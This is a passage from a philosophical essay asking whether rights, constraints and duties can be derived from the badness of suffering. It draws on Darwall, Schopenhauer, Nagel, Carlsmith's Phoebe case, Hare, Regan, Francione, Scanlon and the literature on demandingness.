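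Step 4 of the argument is supposed to lead from reasons to rules. If her grief is bad, people have a reason to want it to end. A duty to help her requires more than such a reason, because someone with a reason to do something may still be free not to do it. A rule against drugging her limits how people may act on that reason.

### Getting off someone's foot

In *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, the philosopher Stephen Darwall (2007) illustrates the difference with a man who is standing on your foot. You might get him to move without speaking, by wincing so that he sees you are in pain. If he sympathises, he will see your pain as a bad state that there is reason to end. This reason is agent-neutral, since a bystander who could push him off would have it too.

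You might instead demand that he move. You would be claiming a right against him, or speaking for the moral community, whose members expect one another not to tread on feet, or both. This second reason depends on your authority to make the demand, and it applies to him as the person whose foot is on yours. If he accepts it, he must also accept that you may complain if he doesn't move.

Darwall also imagines a man who takes great care never to step on anyone's foot, but thinks he answers to no one for this, not even God. In Darwall's view, this man respects a rule but not the people whose feet he avoids, and he does not really believe he has an obligation. Darwall follows John Stuart Mill in holding that a duty is something others may exact from a person, like a debt.

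Darwall concludes from this, much as Hume might, that obligations and rights cannot be derived from premises that do not mention anyone's authority to make demands. So a description of how good or bad the world would be cannot by itself show that anybody has a duty. Darwall does not think this refutes utilitarianism, because a utilitarian could argue for the further premise that everyone has the authority to demand equal attention to their interests.

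Darwall (2017) later proposed that moral reasons are considerations that tend to create obligations. If Darwall is right, anyone who grants the suffering principle, which uses the phrase "moral reason", has already granted that suffering tends to create duties. That makes step 4 easier to establish but step 2 harder, since Nagel's example of burn patients shows at most that everybody has a reason to want the pain to stop.

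The calf cannot demand anything. Darwall can still say that the walker has a duty to help it, because other people, as members of the moral community, may demand this of him. But a right in Darwall's sense also includes the standing to seek compensation, to let someone off or to forgive, and a calf can do none of these things. Neither can a baby, so people who think babies have rights must appeal to guardians who can make demands for them. A calf could have a guardian too, whose authority would presumably come from the fact that the calf matters for its own sake. The claim that its suffering matters, together with a premise about guardians, would then support a right.

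### When helping requires injuring

Schopenhauer's maxim was to harm nobody and help everyone as far as one can. Suppose a dam is about to burst above a village. An engineer can save the village by opening a sluice, but the water will sweep through a shepherd's hut and break his legs. Under the first half of the maxim she must leave the sluice shut, and under the second she must open it.

Marshall and Mehl, in *Schopenhauer's Five-Dimensional Normative Ethics*, find that the maxim sorts actions into four tiers at most:

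1. Actions that harm nobody and help as much as possible.
2. Actions that harm nobody but help less than they could.
3. Actions that harm someone and help as much as possible.
4. Actions that harm someone and help less than they could.

Only the order of the two clauses suggests that the second tier is better than the third. If it is, the engineer should let the village drown. The maxim also doesn't rank actions within a tier. A billionaire who gives ten dollars to charity ranks the same as one who gives ten thousand, because both could give more. The maxim doesn't guarantee that a right action is always available either. Schopenhauer seems to have accepted that duties can conflict so that whatever a person does is wrong.

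He did propose measuring injustice by dividing the harm to the victim by the benefit to the wrongdoer. This explains why a starving man who steals a loaf does less wrong than a rich man who takes a poor man's last possession. But Marshall and Mehl point out that it also makes murdering 40 people for 40 cookies less unjust than murdering two people for one cookie. Nor does it give an answer in the engineer's case, because she gains nothing for herself and the harm would have to be divided by zero.

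Marshall and Mehl defend the maxim's simplicity by explaining that Schopenhauer wanted principles to restrain selfishness and malice, and thought selfish people would find it easier to bend a subtler rule. That is a good reason to teach children the maxim, but the engineer, who is neither selfish nor malicious, still does not know what to do.

Persson has also considered such cases. According to Marshall, he speculates that Schopenhauer might have let the demand to help justify some injuries, at least for very compassionate people. Persson himself thinks that compassion cannot be the only basis of morality, and that our sense of justice is distinct from it, whether justice is a matter of desert, rights or equality. The engineer's case supports him. She can feel for everybody involved, and her compassion will presumably favour the village, so if she hesitates to break an innocent man's legs,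 something other than compassion is the reason. But if justice is separate from compassion, it needs its own justification.

### Causing pain and failing to prevent it

The engineer's hesitation depends on a difference between harming someone and failing to help. The calf's pain is the same whether the walker leaves it in the wire or someone else drives it there, and the suffering principle gives both people an equally strong reason to prevent that pain. Most people would still think much worse of the person who drove it there.

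After arguing that pain is bad from everyone's point of view, Nagel devoted his last lecture to reasons that this badness does not seem to explain. Where only pain is at stake, he thinks you should give your only dose of painkiller to an injured stranger whose pain is much worse than yours. But he also describes a car accident on a lonely road. Your friends are badly hurt, and you run to a house where an old woman is looking after her small grandchild. She has a car but no phone. She does not believe you and locks herself in the bathroom. You cannot find the keys, but she might tell you where they are if you twisted the child's arm outside the door.

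If you counted only the suffering, you would twist a child's arm to get your friends a doctor, because leaving them without one is a much greater evil. Nagel thinks it is hard not to see this as a serious dilemma, and that there must therefore be a special reason against twisting the arm. Philosophers call such reasons constraints. They are agent-relative, since the reason is for *you* not to twist the arm. You would not have to give up your friends' rescue to stop somebody else from twisting a child's arm.

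This is puzzling, because the child's pain seems to give everyone the same reason to prevent it, whoever causes it. Nagel answers that if you twist the arm, you are aiming at the child's pain, so you would twist harder if it didn't hurt. When the child cries that it hurts, he is giving you a reason to stop, but you treat it as a reason to go on. Nagel describes this as "swimming head-on against the normative current". If you bruised the child by accident as you ran to the car, you would not be guided by his pain in this way.

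Nagel's constraint allows the engineer to open the sluice. She knows that the shepherd will be hurt, but his injuries do nothing to save the village, and she would be glad if he were away. Schopenhauer's maxim leaves this case unsettled. Nagel's constraint also comes closer than most limits to following from the badness of suffering alone, since aiming at pain is wrong only because pain is something to avoid. But it still requires the premise that a person's aims matter as well as what happens.

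Nagel is not certain that this premise is true. Someone looking at the story from outside could say that your friends' rescue guides you, with the child's pain as a regrettable part of it. Nagel thinks people cannot give up either this outside view or the view of the person twisting the child's arm. He calls this a dilemma with "no natural resolution".

### Phoebe and the machine

Carlsmith's story of Phoebe suggests a limit on what may be done that, unlike constraints against causing pain, does not concern suffering. Phoebe is a physicist whose neighbour, Allan, believes that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves. He shuts her in a machine against her written wishes and puts an unconscious android in her place, and her family never notice the difference. Wendell, who lives across the street and can see through walls, wants to take an axe to the glass vat in which she floats.

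Carlsmith says that his intuition rests on Allan overriding a decision Phoebe was entitled to make, not on whether he made her life or the world worse. A hedonist can reply that people who drug their neighbours for the neighbours' own good are usually mistaken about what that good is, and that we are right to distrust them. This explains much of our horror. But Allan, by stipulation, has made no such mistake, and Wendell, who has seen everything, is still horrified.

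Someone who accepts the suffering principle can agree with Wendell, because the principle does not imply that only suffering gives people reasons. But if he is right, at least one limit on what people may do has a source other than the badness of suffering. That limit may not protect every being that can suffer. If Allan had given a caged hen the illusion of a meadow, Wendell might have thanked him. Hens have preferences but, as far as anyone knows, no opinion about whether their lives should be real.

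### Firm rules as rules of thumb

One way to get firm limits without adding new values is to treat them as useful habits. Hare's *Moral Thinking* distinguishes two levels of thought. At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles they learned growing up, such as not hurting children and keeping promises. At the critical level, they choose those principles by their results and settle conflicts between them. Hare argued that only an archangel who knew everything and had no biases could do without the simple principles. A frightened man outside a bathroom door will overestimate the chance that twisting an arm will work, so it is better if he cannot seriously consider it.

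This account adds two things to the premise about suffering: a rule for weighing everybody's interests together, and facts about human error. Its great merit is that it can protect any being that can suffer. For example, "Never keep a sow in a crate she cannot turn round in" might be an excellent rule of thumb, because farmers who judged each case separately would often decide in their own favour.

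The weakness is that rules of thumb affect only how people should decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* points out that, on a two-level view, any act that fails to do the most good is still objectively wrong. If twisting the child's arm would have saved your friends, you did the wrong thing by refraining, although nobody should blame you. And if Allan did increase the balance of pleasure over pain, he did the right thing by a method that nobody should recommend. Wendell would not accept that as an explanation of what Allan did wrong.

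Rule-consequentialists try to close this gap by making rules decide which acts are right. On one version, an act is right if it fits the set of rules whose acceptance by about 90 per cent of people would have the best results. But then someone must explain why you should keep a rule when breaking it would do more good, and that explanation will be another premise, beyond the badness of suffering. The encyclopedia raises the question of how plausible it is that the rightness of real acts depends on what would happen under an agreement that is only imagined.

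### A separate principle of rights

The American philosopher Tom Regan thought morality had to start with limits on what may be done. He complained that utilitarians treat individuals like cups, valuing the sweet or bitter liquid inside but not the cup. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), he argued that certain individuals have equal value in their own right, and that nobody may treat them merely as a means to good results. He called them "subjects-of-a-life", beings with beliefs, desires, memories, some sense of their own future and a welfare that matters to them. His clearest cases were normal mammals at least a year old.

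Regan did not base rights solely on the capacity to suffer. A creature that could feel pain but had no memory or desires would not clearly qualify, though he left open whether it might have rights on some other ground.

The American legal scholar Gary Francione bases rights on sentience alone. In *Introduction to Animal Rights* (2000), he argued that every sentient being has a right not to be anyone's property, so on his view even a kind farmer wrongs his calves by owning them. Most people say that animals should not suffer unnecessarily, but Francione argued that this means little as long as animals are property, because we almost always put an owner's interests ahead of those of a thing he owns. He compared animal welfare laws to the laws that were supposed to protect slaves from cruelty while leaving them slaves.

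Francione's argument seems to get a right out of equal consideration, but it can be read in two ways. If it means that owners are bad judges, it is a claim about human beings, and the right is an especially firm rule of thumb. Strict laws and regular inspections might then work as well as abolition. If it means that using a sentient being as a resource is wrong even when that use never makes it suffer, then Francione, like Regan, has added a moral premise that does not follow from the badness of suffering.

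Rights also conflict, so those who believe in them need principles for choosing between them. Regan imagined a lifeboat with four people and a dog, and room for only four. He thought the dog should go overboard because it would lose less by dying than any of the people would, and that even a million dogs should go overboard to save one person. Many readers found this hard to reconcile with his view that the dog has equal value.

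### Rules that people could agree to

The philosopher Thomas Scanlon offers another source of limits in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On his view, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. In one example, a technician named Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station and is getting extremely painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks that Jones should not have to wait, however many people are watching, because no single viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as his.

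Scanlon's view handles several hard cases well. Phoebe could reasonably reject a principle that let her neighbours improve her life by force, and the widow could reject one that let her son drug her tea. Scanlon adds to the premise about suffering the idea that people owe each other a justification. Suffering is then one good ground for rejecting a principle, but a person can have others.

Carruthers thinks of morality as a contract between rational agents, and he gave animals no direct protection because they cannot reject a principle. Scanlon considered letting trustees object on behalf of creatures that cannot speak for themselves. He also thought that an animal's pain gives people a reason to prevent it, apart from what they owe each other. Both suggestions are sensible. But if a calf gets a trustee and a gatepost does not, the reason is presumably that the calf can suffer, so the agreement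 is not what makes the calf matter. We can then use the idea of agreement to work out what the trustee can insist on.

### One's own children

A father has one dose of painkiller, and his daughter and a neighbour's boy have equally bad toothaches. If he gives the dose to his daughter, is he treating equal suffering unequally?

Sidgwick and other utilitarians have argued that people usually do the most good by looking after those they know best, even if everyone counts equally. The father, for example, knows which story will settle his daughter. But that knowledge is irrelevant when either child could swallow the medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that well-off people can hardly doubt that a thousand dollars would benefit starving strangers more than their own families.

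Nagel suggests a better defence in his lecture. He thinks personal ties give people reasons that others need not share, as the ambition to run a marathon does. So the father has two reasons to give his daughter the painkiller. Her pain gives everyone a reason to help her, exactly as strong as the reason the boy's pain gives them to help him, and the father has a further reason because she is his child.

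This removes the contradiction that parents seem to face in step 3. The father can agree that the boy's pain counts equally and still help his daughter first. But the suffering principle then settles much less than it seemed to, because something else has to determine how strong his further reason to help her is. Most people would let him put his daughter first if both children had toothaches. Few would let him treat her toothache before the boy's broken leg, and hardly anyone would let him take medicine out of the boy's hand for her.

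Nagel warns that a morality that leaves people plenty of room for private concerns may be selfishness in disguise. He also suggests relieving the conflict between those concerns and the impersonal good by making institutions such as the state responsible for much of that good. If taxes pay for a dentist for every child, fathers will seldom have to choose between helping their own children and helping other people's.

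### How much sacrifice is owed

If people had to relieve suffering whenever the reason to do so was stronger than their reasons not to, they would have to give to famine relief until giving more would harm them as much as it helped others. It would also be wrong to spend an evening watching television whenever they could do more good at a food bank. Singer supports a strong duty to give with the example of a child drowning in a pond, whom you could save by wading in and getting your clothes dirty. He argues that distance and the number of other people who could help make no moral difference, so people must also save distant children when doing so requires little sacrifice.

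The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the pond example does not show that people must make enormous sacrifices. Showing that would require a case in which nearly everyone agrees that you must, for instance, lose both legs to save the child. The duty to save the child may also be a special duty of rescue rather than a general duty to do good. Suppose you pass the pond on your way to make an urgent donation that will save two lives. If you had only a general duty to do good, you should walk on, but many people think you must stop.

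In his chapter *Demandingness as an Objection to Norms*, Persson argues that being too demanding is not an objection to a moral rule. Any reasonable morality, he argues, includes some very demanding norms, such as a norm to let yourself be tortured to death if this is necessary to save a million people from the same fate. Strict rules about rights and promises can be demanding too. Marshall reports Persson's example of a debtor who must repay a loan even though doing so will cause him great hardship and bring nobody much benefit. Persson allows that people may not be to blame for breaking a very demanding norm. It may even be wise for them to aim at an easier norm if trying and failing to keep the harder one would do damage.

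This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a true morality must be comfortable. It works less well against someone convinced that healthy people need not give a kidney to a stranger. Persson would have to say that they may be acting wrongly by keeping both kidneys but are not to blame. On Darwall's account, obligations are what others may hold us to, so it is hard to see how someone could calmly break one, without an excuse such as panic or ignorance, and not be to blame. If nobody may blame the person who keeps both kidneys, perhaps giving one is admirable but not a duty.

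Sobel argues that supporters of the objection must explain which burdens count as especially demanding, and why morality should give priority to avoiding those. A person who keeps both kidneys avoids an operation, but the patient then spends years on dialysis. The encyclopedia's reply is that a duty makes demands only on the person who has it, so morality does not demand the patient's misery. That is true, but it does not explain why the donor's operation should matter more than the patient's dialysis. Anyone who thinks it should is relying on the difference between requiring a loss and allowing one, or on a special permission to put oneself first, and neither is part of the suffering principle.

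*The Division of Normativity and a Defence of Demanding Moral Theories* defends demanding theories by treating morality as just one of several kinds of guidance. People might then be morally required to give a kidney even if, all things considered, they could reasonably keep it. This allows morality to be as demanding as one likes, but it weakens morality's authority. A strict ethical code was supposed to bind people whatever they care about, but on this view someone could admit to breaking the code and reasonably ask why that should settle what they do.

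### Vague rules and incomplete rules

The rule "Do not keep a dog in a small kennel" is vague because some kennels are neither clearly too small nor clearly large enough. Legislators can fix this by setting a minimum area in square metres. The exact figure will be a little arbitrary, but they don't need any new moral idea to choose it.

Schopenhauer's maxim has a different defect. It is incomplete without a principle that ranks helping against harming, so the engineer would not know whether to open the sluice even if Schopenhauer had defined "harm" precisely.

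The suffering principle is a little vague, since it is unclear whether mild hunger before lunch counts as suffering, but the disputes about constraints and sacrifice do not involve such borderline cases. Everybody agrees that twisting the child's arm hurts him, that Phoebe refused the machine, and that dialysis is miserable. They disagree about whether a person's aims, another person's refusal, family ties and the burden of helping make a moral difference, and the suffering principle mentions none of these.

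Adding principles that do mention them often replaces one defect with the other. In *The Ethics of Agency*, Smith (2025) defends two moral principles, one like a constraint and the other like a duty to promote the good, and holds that people must weigh them against each other. Nagel similarly allows that a strong enough reason can override a constraint. So there is a rule for every case, but its limits are vague. Perhaps you may not twist a child's arm to save two friends but may do so to save a city, and nobody can say how many lives would be enough.

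It is easy to write a code that is precise and complete. "Always minimise total suffering, and toss a coin if there is a tie" classifies every choice, provided that suffering can be measured. This rule would require the engineer to open the sluice, and would require the son to drug his mother's tea if she would never find out.
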